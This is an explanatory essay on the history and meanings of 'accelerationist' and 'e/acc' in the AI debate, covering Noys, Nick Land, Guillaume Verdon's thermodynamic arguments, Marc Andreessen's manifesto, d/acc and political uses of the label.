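# "Accelerationist" and "e/acc" as Self-Description and as Attack in the AI Debate

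## Where did the word "accelerationist" come from?

Accelerationism is a family of views that technological or capitalist change should speed up, though people who hold these views disagree about why and toward what end. In the debate about artificial intelligence, the word usually refers to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that started online in 2022 and whose members want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible with little regulation. The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and many of whose members work on AI risk. Many of e/acc's opponents work in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

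Some people use the word proudly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote "We believe in accelerationism" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and explained it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Chris Hyams quoted the same sentence as evidence against accelerationism in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026). Hyams used to run the job site Indeed and sits on the board of a political committee that campaigns for AI guardrails. He argues that the true threat from AI is "the juggernaut of accelerationism" and that the race with China is a pretext.

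Benjamin Noys, the critical theorist who brought the word into philosophy, used it to name a mistake he thought some anti-capitalists were making.

### A critic's word

In the blog post *Accelerationism*, published on 20 October 2008, Noys (2008) described the word as "a term I've coined", but added that somebody might have proposed it without his knowledge. He used it to criticize an old temptation on the revolutionary left, the idea that if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, radicals should push capitalism further, on the principle of "the worse the better". Noys said the idea made him nervous. He preferred the critic Walter Benjamin's suggestion that revolutions may be the human race grabbing for a train's emergency brake.

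Many accounts, including Shaviro's *No Speed Limit* (2015), date the coinage to Noys's 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, but the blog post is two years older. Roger Zelazny had already used the word in his science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), where the accelerationists want to share the advanced technology that a ruling class of self-made gods keeps for itself. Noys writes in *Malign Velocities* (2014) that he had read the novel but noticed the overlap only afterwards, and he attributes it to the unconscious. Zelazny's meaning is closer than Noys's to the current Silicon Valley one.

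In the post, Noys quotes the playwright Bertolt Brecht and the critic Roland Barthes, and calls Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* (1974) "*the* book of accelerationism". He doesn't mention Nick Land, the British philosopher most people now think of first in connection with the word. But in *Malign Velocities* Noys traces his own interest in the subject to the early 1990s, when he read Land's work and coined the label "Deleuzian Thatcherism" for it.

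The "Deleuzian" half refers to Gilles Deleuze, who wrote *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) with Félix Guattari. They held that capitalism constantly detaches people, goods and desires from settled customs and authorities, a process they named deterritorialization, and then ties them down again, for instance in the family. In one passage they asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market, as the Marxist economist Samir Amin was advising poor countries to do. They wondered about doing the opposite, going further with the market's own movement, and borrowed a phrase from Nietzsche for it, "accelerate the process". As Noys reads them, they hoped capitalism would melt down and had no wish to strengthen it. Shaviro thinks that later readers took the passage out of context and made far too much of what was partly a provocation. He has a point, because the lines on which a whole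 school of thought has relied are largely questions, with a "perhaps" in the middle.

Lyotard went further than either. In *Libidinal Economy* he denied that there is any innocent desire outside capitalism that could be turned against it, and wrote that English industrial workers had enjoyed the destruction of their bodies and villages. According to Noys, Lyotard lost most of his friends on the left over the book, and he later called it his "evil book".

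### Land's argument

Land adopted the idea of going further but gave up any hope that it would leave people better off. In the 1990s he taught philosophy at the University of Warwick and led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of graduate students, artists and philosophers who treated computing as the key to markets, genetics and much else. He makes most of his argument in two texts, the talk *Meltdown* (1994), written in dense science-fiction prose, and the much plainer essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017).

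The essay starts with feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct any drift from the set temperature. In positive feedback, a change produces more change of the same kind, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land equates deterritorialization with positive feedback and considers capitalism the great historical example of it. Commerce pays for industry, industry produces more goods to trade, and each makes the other grow.

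Because a loop that feeds on its own output needs nothing outside itself to continue, Land concludes that capitalism has no purpose beyond growth ("It grows in order to grow") and that it runs more and more by itself as the loop tightens. In *Meltdown* he describes markets that "learn to manufacture intelligence". A market tries out products and methods, keeps what makes money and invests the proceeds in the next round, which is roughly how a learning system behaves. Computers make the rounds shorter, and eventually the market produces machines that do the learning themselves. *Meltdown* calls this end point a "technocapital singularity", where "technocapital" means technology and markets seen as one self-reinforcing process.

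In Land's account, people matter to the process only as long as it depends on them. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he wrote in 2017. He was blunter in 1994, when he called man "drag" and wrote that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

Land thinks laws, governments and public opinion try to act as the thermostat but fail. In *Meltdown* he groups them together as the "Human Security System", which is forever attempting to get a grip. By 2017 he was explaining their failure by arguing that deliberation takes time and acceleration uses that time up. By the time a public has noticed a change, argued about it and settled on a response, the situation has changed again. He calls the result "a brake failure", in contrast to Noys, who favours Benjamin's image of an emergency brake. Land's argument also leaves him with nothing to campaign for, and he says the only way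 forward is further in.

The point about time is the most persuasive part of Land's argument, and a reader can accept it without believing that capital has a mind. Land mostly asserts the rest. He allows that capitalism meets "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions", so his argument depends on whether those are weaker than the runaway, but he offers no measure of either. Hyams offers a counterexample. He argues that after the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb in 1949, the United States led an international collaboration on fission rather than deregulating it and handing it to private firms. One controlled technology doesn't refute Land, but he needs to explain evidence of this kind, and he doesn't do so in the essay.

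*Meltdown* does contain something close to a forecast. Land lists historical thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, shrinking from 256 years to 1, so the series approaches 2012 but never passes it. No singularity occurred in 2012, and the 2017 essay sets no date.

Land may never have meant the list as a forecast. He and his circle used the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps to make itself true by circulating, such as a novelist's picture of cyberspace that leads engineers to build one. Land's 1993 description of capitalism as "an invasion from the future", by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of human resources, is the same kind of fiction. It's absurd as physics, but harder to dismiss as a story that might recruit people to build what it describes. Land doesn't take credit for any recruiting.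 In an interview for Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, he said he had "no idea" how far his influence in the tech industry reached, and suggested that on his own view of history it hardly mattered.

Land's politics changed a great deal in the meantime. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) reports that he had a breakdown and left academic life in 1998, then resurfaced in Shanghai as a journalist who praised the war on terror. In 2012 he published a long online essay that gave its name to the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement of bloggers also known as neo-reaction. Its other main figure, Curtis Yarvin, proposes to run states as businesses. Land holds that democracies will ruin themselves by continually moving resources from productive people to unproductive ones. He came to favour authoritarian city-states ruled by computers.

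It isn't obvious why somebody who thinks attempts to slow the process will fail should care what constitution a country has. He could reply that bad politics delays the process, but then people would have some of the control that his thesis denies them.

### Left, right and unconditional

Noys's criticism inadvertently gave his opponents a name that some of them liked. The best-known were Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, who showed him their drafts even though he called himself "an enemy". In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), they argued that capitalism had stopped producing the progress once expected of it. The economist John Maynard Keynes had expected a three-hour working day, but they wrote that people instead got patent wars, slightly better gadgets and work that spreads into the whole of life.

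They wanted to keep existing infrastructure but change its purpose, using it as "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism" under democratic control and with a good deal of planning. They pointed to Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt to help run an economy with computers and economic models, though they admitted that it had failed. They thought technology was necessary but never enough without political action. In their view, Land confused speed with acceleration. A society can move faster while staying within fixed capitalist rules, but acceleration in their sense includes the ability to choose a direction.

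Land's pro-capitalist position is called "right accelerationism". He responded to the manifesto by arguing that Williams and Srnicek had drawn an artificial line between capitalism and technological acceleration, because anything able to keep acceleration going will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This makes his claim that only capital accelerates true by definition, since he would have to call even a planned economy capital if it sped technology up. His view of the movement's prospects was better supported. He observed that by 2017 left accelerationism had fallen back into traditional socialist politics, and Noys, who agrees with Land about very little, also finds that what remains of it on the left has become more sober.

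A younger group, the unconditional accelerationists (u/acc), declined to take either side. Active mainly on blogs and social media, they accept that the process is out of control and refuse to attach a programme to it. The blogger Xenogothic discusses this refusal as "anti-praxis" in *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*. Part of the complaint there is that political thinkers still measure progress by old standards, although capitalism has already changed the people doing the measuring. According to *U/Acc Primer*, the unconditional version differs little from accelerationism's core observations. It's probably the version that follows best from Land's premises, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

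Within about a decade of the word's coinage, "accelerationist" could mean a socialist planner, an enemy of democracy, or someone who thought both planning and democracy were irrelevant. In *Nowhere Fast* (2023), Xenogothic called it "a promiscuous term" and complained that many self-described accelerationists didn't know what accelerationism's claims were.

### The violent sense

"Accelerationism" can also mean militant accelerationism, the far-right doctrine of hastening social collapse by violence, so the word is risky to use without a qualifier. Militant accelerationists attack places where people of different backgrounds and beliefs mix, hoping to turn existing tensions into open conflict. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, compares this with the "strategy of tension" in 1970s Italy, when far-right groups used violence to destabilise the state and build support for authoritarian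 rule. He notes that the attackers often act alone, spread their ideas through manifestos and livestreamed video, and treat ideology more as a label or a meme than as a body of thought.

Militant accelerationism and e/acc share a word but have different aims. The militants want society to break down, while e/acc's supporters want technology and markets to flourish and expect people to benefit. The militants fit the formula in Noys's 2008 post more closely, because they believe that worse is better.

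A headline about "accelerationists" may therefore concern people planning a shooting or people lobbying against an AI bill. A hostile writer can also use the overlap to faintly associate an opponent with terrorism without alleging it. Using the specific terms "e/acc" and "militant accelerationism" removes the ambiguity.

Noys wrote in November 2025 that fewer and fewer people claim accelerationism as a position in debates. He found that it survived mainly among the violent far right and, through e/acc, "in the upper levels of the corporate world", and took both as signs of how durable the right-wing strain has been. But in the same essay he defines accelerationism as a movement that embraces technology in order to break through to a *postcapitalist* future. E/acc barely fits that definition because, as he says, it converges with the capitalist marketplace. He connects it to the older movement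 through the ideas it borrows from Land and from science fiction, and through its demand that governments leave AI development alone.

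## What do e/acc's founders and Marc Andreessen argue?

E/acc's main founding text takes over Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence and tries to derive it from physics. Two pseudonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum-computing researcher who had worked at Google and was about to found Extropic, a company that designs energy-efficient hardware for AI. The *Notes* are a string of bullet points, and Verdon and bayeslord call them "quickly put together". In order, the argument runs roughly like this:

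1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (the part of energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. The universe therefore favours futures with more of this kind of matter in them.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are all cases of this one process at different scales.
3. The process adapts faster when there is more variance, meaning more difference among the things that compete.
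4. Central control reduces variance, and the people in control never know enough to do better than competition would.
5. People should help the process along and not slow it down.
6. So AI should develop freely, and markets should find the uses for it.

Verdon and bayeslord give reasons for the first four premises but hardly any for the fifth. They present it as the movement's aim, which is to follow the "will of the universe".

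### The physics

The *Notes* derive premise 1 from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No theorem has that name, which merges three separate results. Jarzynski's equality relates the work done on a system, over many repetitions, to the change in the system's free energy. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem connects how a system close to equilibrium responds to a small push with how it jitters randomly when undisturbed. Crooks's theorem, from 1999, compares a process with the same process running backwards. The three are closely related and e/acc needs only Crooks's theorem, so a defender can fairly call the name a slip.

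By Crooks's theorem, a path that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is likelier than its exact reversal by a factor of exp(Q/kT), where k is a constant of nature. If Q is ten times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. This is presumably why Verdon and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures energy. But the exponential only compares a path with its own reversal. It explains why two bacteria practically never merge back into one, but it doesn't give the probability that the nutrients would become bacteria in the first place. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes the same point about a path that absorbs work, which is likelier than its own reversal but not necessarily likelier than a different path from the same starting point.

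The *Notes* cite the physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation", which claims more than Crooks does. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), England and colleagues argue that when an outside force keeps driving a collection of matter, the matter tends towards organised states that are unusually good at absorbing and dissipating energy from that force. They expect this whether or not anything in the system can copy itself, so the theory doesn't single out life, let alone intelligence.

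*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds no error in England's equation but concludes that it's little help in predicting anything as large as a biosphere. The equation compares the chances of two possible end states. A state is more likely if it involves high and steady dissipation or is close to thermal equilibrium. It is less likely if reaching it takes many complicated steps. E/acc relies on dissipation and leaves out the other two factors. Mercury takes in roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and turns it into heat just as thoroughly, yet nothing lives there. The difference lies in the chemistry, so predicting life would still require studying that chemistry.

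England's theory also requires an outside source of usable energy, as the Sun is for the Earth. The universe as a whole has no known source of this kind, so the theory doesn't apply to it. If producing entropy were the goal, black holes would be far better at it than life. The LessWrong essay calculates that throwing a bacterial colony's food into an ordinary stellar black hole produces more entropy than the bacteria could by eating it, however long they breed.

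Verdon now has a reply to the point about black holes. In July 2026 he restated the doctrine in an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, where he measures progress by how much free energy a civilisation captures and uses to maintain itself and grow, which a black hole doesn't do. This measure is more sensible, but the theorem no longer supports it, because England's equation counts dissipated work in the same way whether it runs a city or warms a rock. Verdon told Hsu that he is working on a more careful version with people from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's lab. So far, the physics allows a future full of intelligent life but doesn't make it the expected one.

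### Variance and control

Premise 3 comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the *Notes*' version, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

Suppose a population has three equally common variants that leave 1, 2 and 3 copies of themselves per round. Mean fitness is 2. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. After one round the variants make up 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 of the population, so mean fitness is (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3)/6 = 7/3. The rise of 1/3 equals the variance divided by the old mean, (2/3)/2. If all three variants had left 2 copies, the variance would have been zero and the mean wouldn't have changed.

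Fitness here is only a count of copies. The arithmetic would be the same for three crops, three strains of a virus, or three apps that spread when users recruit their friends, and it doesn't depend on whether the winner is good for people. Verdon seems to accept this in particular cases. He complained to Hsu about slot machines and TikTok "brain rot", which he blamed on the idea that pleasure is what matters, but slot machines and TikTok also did very well in the market.

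The best reply is that markets differ from viruses because customers choose what they buy, so success in a market is at least some evidence of benefit. This is a good argument about most goods, but it's weaker when a sale harms people who aren't part of it, which is the case that worries AI safety researchers most.

The example is also awkward for e/acc, because it shows that competition reduces variety unless something supplies more of it. After ten rounds the fittest variant makes up more than 98 per cent of the population, and almost no variance is left. A person who cares about variance might therefore want antitrust law as well as free markets. Verdon told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest, and he wants open-source models and a constitutional right to own AI computing power as protection against it.

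Premise 4 is stronger because it does not depend on thermodynamics. Verdon and bayeslord argue that regulators must rely on models simple enough for people to understand, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spoils everything below. These are good reasons to doubt that a government agency could plan AI development. They are much weaker objections to a narrow prohibition, because writing one takes far less knowledge than writing a plan.

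Verdon told Hsu that he used to want pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important, with a few simple controls at the top, as when the Federal Reserve sets an interest rate. He allowed that there might eventually be some AI regulation, but he likes none of the current proposals and thinks "no regulation is best" for now.

Hsu told Verdon that AI safety advocates would probably answer that society should keep as much variance as it can while cutting the risk of outcomes that are terrible for humans. Verdon said this is impossible because disruptive breakthroughs come from the same unpredictable extremes as terrible outcomes. He compared acceleration to investing, where wealth compounds for people who take calculated risks but not for those who stay out of the market. But an investor who loses everything has nothing left to compound, and extinction would be that kind of loss.

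### Why help the universe?

Even if the universe did favour growing civilisations, it wouldn't follow that people should help it. A reader's comment under the *Notes* imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. Even a flawless account of the nitrogen cycle would give the doctor no reason to let her die. The LessWrong essay adds that infants long tended to die of natural causes, that people were right to resist this, and that a tendency people are free to resist can't be very strong.

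Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" expresses a better argument than the one in the *Notes*, because it doesn't assume that people should further whatever the universe tends toward. The argument is that groups that stop adapting lose out to groups that continue, so anyone who wants something to last has to keep up. This holds only if nobody can restrain the competition. Hsu pointed out that slowing AI everywhere would take something like a world government, which he and Verdon both regard as a worse danger than AI. Much of the real disagreement between e/acc and its opponents is over this judgment about political institutions, which thermodynamics can't settle.

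When Hsu raised the view of people who mainly want humans to survive, Verdon answered that they should look impartially, from the outside, at the competition among all genes and ideas to persist. Humans who stay as they are will gradually die out, he said, though they could alter their genes or merge with machines. This sounds more like a warning about acceleration than a reason to support it, at least to people who like humans roughly as they are.

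Verdon has also tried to redefine what is good. He regards pleasure and pain as noisy signals of how likely a creature is to persist, and concludes that ethics should measure persistence directly. His view of pain may well explain why it evolved. But few people who have had migraines would accept the implication that a lifetime of them would hardly matter if they didn't shorten anyone's life or leave anyone with fewer children.

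The *Notes* declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". In them, Verdon called himself a post-humanist and expected consciousness to move into other materials to reach the stars. In a post that Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes, Verdon told rivals who want to build an AI god in the human image that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

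If machines are to inherit the future, it matters a great deal whether they'll experience anything. The *Notes* dismiss the worry about "zombies", meaning intelligent systems with no inner life, on the ground that conscious intelligence would have an evolutionary advantage. Verdon and bayeslord treat this as established, but it is only a hope. The best evidence for it is that consciousness evolved in animals, so it was probably useful to them. But selection acts on what a system does. If a zombie could do everything a conscious being can, selection wouldn't favor the conscious one, and if consciousness does improve performance, engineers might still find another way to get the same improvement.

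### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen argues for much the same policy on economic grounds. His manifesto, posted on 16 October 2023, leaves out the thermodynamics, although he later discussed e/acc's thermodynamic roots in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), a podcast with James Ellis.

Andreessen argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He thinks free markets are the best way to organise it, since no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. He borrows Land's idea of technocapital and calls it "the techno-capital machine". In this machine, trade lets people specialise, which lowers prices and leaves buyers with money to spend. Their wants are endless, so entrepreneurs invent new goods to sell them, and the cycle begins again at a higher level. Andreessen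 professes accelerationism as a way to keep this cycle going forever.

Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us". His best evidence is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else. This is strong evidence that people have shared the gains from past inventions, but it doesn't measure the harm an invention might do, and AI could do more harm than earlier inventions. He also argues that comparative advantage guarantees high employment however good the machines become. Comparative advantage does mean that people would still have something worth trading, but it doesn't guarantee that they would earn enough to live on.

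XG (2023) calls e/acc "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism" in *Effective Accelerationism*, a post on the Xenogothic blog. That's a fair description of most of Andreessen's manifesto. It fits Verdon less well, because he looks forward to non-biological successors and market optimists usually don't.

The manifesto's harshest claim is that deaths caused by slowing AI down are "a form of murder". Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so slowing it down will lead to deaths. That argument deserves to be taken seriously, because delay can kill and the victims are easy to overlook when nobody can name them. But murder requires an intention to kill, and people who want to slow AI usually want to prevent deaths.

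The accusation also leaves out the lives a delay might save. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying AI by a year would cause a million deaths, but that AI might otherwise kill all eight billion people. The delay would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. The case for delay therefore depends on the size of the risk and on whether a delay would reduce it, and Andreessen estimates neither. He lists "existential risk", along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", among the names for what he calls a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology.

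Andreessen writes that "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas", but he doesn't keep to this consistently. A few lines later he attributes to "our elites" a trendy, nihilistic wish for "more suffering and death", and he describes people who hold the bad ideas as captured and full of resentment. He proposes to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted, which assumes the point in dispute.

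The manifesto has a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" in place of endnotes, headed by the handles of Beff Jezos and bayeslord. It includes Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later supported Mussolini. Andreessen also adapts a passage from Marinetti's 1909 manifesto without naming him. Marinetti described poetry as a violent assault on unknown forces, and Andreessen replaces "poetry" with "technology". But the list also includes Bertrand Russell, Andy Warhol and the fictional John Galt. Nobody could agree with all of them, so a name on the list is weak evidence of what Andreessen believes.

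### How the three differ

Land, Verdon and Andreessen all want fewer restraints on AI, but they disagree about nearly everything underneath.

| | What should accelerate? | Do humans benefit? | Can anyone steer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Land** | Capital, which he equates with AI | No, except in passing | People can affect the speed but not the destination |
| **Verdon** | The growth of intelligence and energy use | They can, if they adapt or merge with machines | Nobody can stop progress, but people can shape it |
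| **Andreessen** | Technology and markets | Yes, they are the point of it | Yes, people are the masters of technology |

Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but reversed his conclusion, and the two differ most over who benefits. d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* notes that Land would firmly deny being an optimist, however Andreessen classifies him. In Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, an October 2025 interview for the Spectator, Land said that "The acceleration isn't progress." The New Yorker describes a party in San Francisco where the musician Grimes asked Land whether people could direct the machines towards human ends or whether AI would simply eat the universe. He predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe is more beautiful.

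Land doesn't mention e/acc by name in his published conversations with Sobchak, with Compact or with the philosopher Vincent Lê. He comes closest to judging it in Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, where he discusses communists who want to speed capitalism up because they expect it to abolish work. He thinks they're wrong about where it leads, but if they recommend acceleration, he says, "then I'm your brother". By that standard, he would have to count Verdon and Andreessen as allies too, since both recommend acceleration.

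Land has conceded more about people's ability to steer capitalism than his older writing suggests. When Lê proposed that politics can speed capitalism up or slow it down but never change where it ends, Land said Lê had it "exactly right". He also said that China had been "stupendously good" at preventing capitalism for most of its history, which is a much larger exception to his claim of "brake failure" than the control of atomic fission. He told Sobchak that people can't command the process but can move with it.

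Andreessen's position is simpler. He wants people to steer technology, but mainly as inventors and customers, and he treats as enemies most of the public bodies through which they might steer it together.

Verdon holds two views that are hard to reconcile. He told Hsu that people don't have the power to stop progress, and later in the same conversation that the world is "way more steerable than you think". He takes some credit for steering it, saying that he created the Beff Jezos character as a deliberately extreme voice to pull opinion away from AI regulation, and that "we won", at least for now. But if a few people posting online could shift a country's AI policy, their opponents could presumably shift it the other way.

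## Who calls themselves accelerationist, and who is called one by others?

### A badge

Verdon launched e/acc in May 2022 with a tweet from his Beff Jezos account, two months before he and bayeslord posted the *Notes*. The name was a jab at effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he described e/acc as "a direct product" of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and invited people to join "this new endeavour". He has since admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", meaning a deliberately silly or provocative post.

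Several users replied by asking what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was now "just a buzzword", and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the tech industry, called e/acc's supporters "absolutely bonkers". The name still caught on with Andreessen, Garry Tan (president of the startup incubator Y Combinator), co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom, and the science investor Jim O'Neill. Some of them, including Andreessen according to Studio Dirt, added "e/acc" to their display names or profiles as a sign of solidarity.

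The appeal of the "e/acc" badge is easy to see. Strangers on a crowded site can use it to see who is probably on their side. It is only five characters long, and people can use it without reading the *Notes*. Because the launch was partly a joke, a user who is asked whether he really wants machines to succeed humanity can also say he was joking.

The label "e/acc" is poor evidence of what a person believes. A founder who puts it in his profile may accept the movement's thermodynamic arguments, or may just be tired of hearing that his industry is dangerous. The New Atlantis attributes much of e/acc's appeal to the second motive, since many of the technologists who took to it don't work on AI. It also observes that what e/acc opposed was clear before its goals were.

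In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Verdon was behind the Beff Jezos account. Fortune (2023) noted that some people called this "doxing" (exposing someone's identity against their will), while Forbes defended it as being in the public interest. Readers had some reason to want to know, because a leading voice against AI regulation turned out to be founding an AI hardware company. Verdon told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of his persona was "what gets algorithmically amplified". That fits his later description of Beff Jezos as a deliberately extreme voice. The account's fiercest posts are therefore an unreliable guide to what he thinks, and even less reliable as a guide to what others who use the label think.

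The intensity also drew a warning from Grimes. In an online discussion before the Forbes article, she told e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out", and said that panicked non-profits were starting to agitate for government regulation.

### Rival claims to the word

Tan objected when the YouTuber Joe Scott made a video linking e/acc to the older accelerationism and its hope that worsening conditions would lead to better ones. "I am a moderate Democrat and centrist and e/acc is nonpartisan," he replied, in a tweet that XG quotes. An informal Twitter poll at the time gave his claim some support, with e/acc's supporters split about evenly between left and right, though such polls are weak evidence.

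The claim looks weaker now. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Andreessen, a former Democrat, gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign. But *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, says that the political committees he and his allies fund support candidates of both parties who favour AI growth.

XG, who still identifies as an accelerationist, found Tan's tweet very funny because a prominent e/acc supporter was confirming what many older accelerationists had already decided, that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism". XG's serious complaint is that e/acc has dropped the goal of revolution. The left-wing bloggers who took up accelerationism after 2008 wanted to speed up the desires that capitalism creates and can't satisfy, so that people would want something beyond capitalism. Tan, by contrast, wants "human abundance" and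 expects capitalism to supply it.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced the term d/acc, a variation on e/acc, in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin accepts much of e/acc's case. In consecutive section headings, he writes that delaying technology has "very high costs" and that AI is "fundamentally different from other tech" and deserves unique care. The "d" stands for several things, including defensive, decentralised and differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) writes that people should speed technology up but favour the kinds that improve their ability to defend themselves over the kinds that help them do harm.

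Buterin has used geography to explain why the balance between attack and defence matters. On the open Mongolian steppe, where attack is easy, people had to conquer or be conquered. An island is easier to defend, so its people could be freer and more open to foreigners. He wants technology to make the rest of the world more like islands and mountains.

Applying d/acc requires somebody to decide which technologies count as defensive, which can be difficult. An AI system that finds software flaws, for example, helps both the company that wants to repair them and the thief who wants to use them. D/acc gives a direction for research funding, but it settles fewer hard cases than its name suggests.

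Buterin, one of the best-known people with a label ending in "/acc", is also willing to use the law. According to Coinlive's summary, in January 2025 he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI systems legally liable, and putting a mechanism in industrial-scale hardware that would allow a global "soft pause". Verdon, by contrast, thinks no regulation is best for now, although both men worry about a few organisations controlling AI. They debated whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress on *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z.

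### What reporters and politicians mean by it

By 2025 "accelerationist" had become a word for a faction in Washington. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, called the launch of President Trump's AI Action Plan that July a victory lap for "the so-called AI 'accelerationists'". She named David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, as their leader in Washington. She defines accelerationists neutrally, as people who want companies to develop and deploy AI as quickly as possible and who think too much caution does more harm than good. She also gives their reasons fairly, including that the United States must reach superintelligence before China, a reason that plays no part in Verdon's thermodynamics. Her criticism is in the headline, where ethics and safety "get left behind".

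Goldman's "so-called" is a reason for caution about the label. She describes Sacks and two other officials, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, as leading the push to speed up AI, but she doesn't report that any of them uses the label.

Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, uses "accelerationist" for a rival faction on the right. In January 2026 he told Mitchell that "the accelerationists have deep roots" in the White House's technology policy office, and he also named Sacks and Elon Musk as accelerationists. He called the office "basically captive" to tech "Broligarchs". Mitchell uses the word more neutrally, for one of four coalitions competing for Trump's attention. The others are populists worried about jobs, whom Bannon leads, pro-family conservatives, and people worried about China.

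Some of Bannon's allegations are easy to check. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen's firm before he joined the White House, and the firm has backed a $100 million political committee that campaigns against strict AI safeguards. These are good reasons to watch for a conflict of interest, but they don't establish that anyone is captive. Tim Estes, who runs a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the groups opposed to the "tech accelerationist crowd" make up more than 80 per cent of Trump's base, though the article cites no poll to support that.

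Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (March 2026) places the whole industry between two poles, accelerationists and "doomers", who think that extinction is all but certain unless people radically constrain AI. It presents the accelerationists' case at its strongest, including the argument, also made by Andreessen, that delay leads to deaths, and the argument that safety rules would burden startups far more than the large labs that can afford compliance staff. But it accuses accelerationists of rarely acknowledging how well their principles match their "crass material interests". It also credits the word "accelerationist" to the online enthusiasts behind e/acc, who appeared about fourteen years after Noys used it.

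AFP's September 2026 guide mixes description and accusation in the sentence that defines accelerationists. It defines them as people who believe in technology's advance, its inevitability and its benefit to society, and adds that they "make their fortunes on its success", which suggests a possible motive for their beliefs. That charge also fits people the guide lists as doomers, such as Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The guide does report that critics call him a hypocrite.

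Reporters also disagree about who belongs where. Vox puts OpenAI and Google towards the accelerationist end, but AFP puts both in a cautious middle. Bannon counts Musk as an accelerationist, while AFP notes that Musk backed OpenAI partly because he feared what Google would do with AI, and that he signed a 2023 letter asking labs to pause. In a guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) avoids the problem by describing a range of competing voices, "not a clash between two opposing sides".

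The harshest critics use the name e/acc as an accusation. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) calls Andreessen's manifesto "21st century fascism in digital clothing". It mainly argues that he wants markets to replace democratic control over technology, which would let the owners of large companies decide everybody's future. That is a serious objection to the manifesto but an odd definition of fascism, since fascist states controlled their economies closely. Andreessen's admiration for Marinetti would be better evidence for the comparison.

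Ezra Klein of the New York Times challenged the label in a column that Fortune quotes, describing what he named reactionary futurism as "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice". He thinks contempt for much of society turns people against growth, so the loudest accelerationists may slow it down. Grimes made an early version of this point in her warning.

Other critics see e/acc and effective altruism as related rather than opposed. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and Gebru coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping movements including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Mathur (2026) explains in *P(doom)* that they saw these movements as growing from shared traditions and assumptions. Torres treats e/acc as an extension of this group.

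### Seven people and their labels

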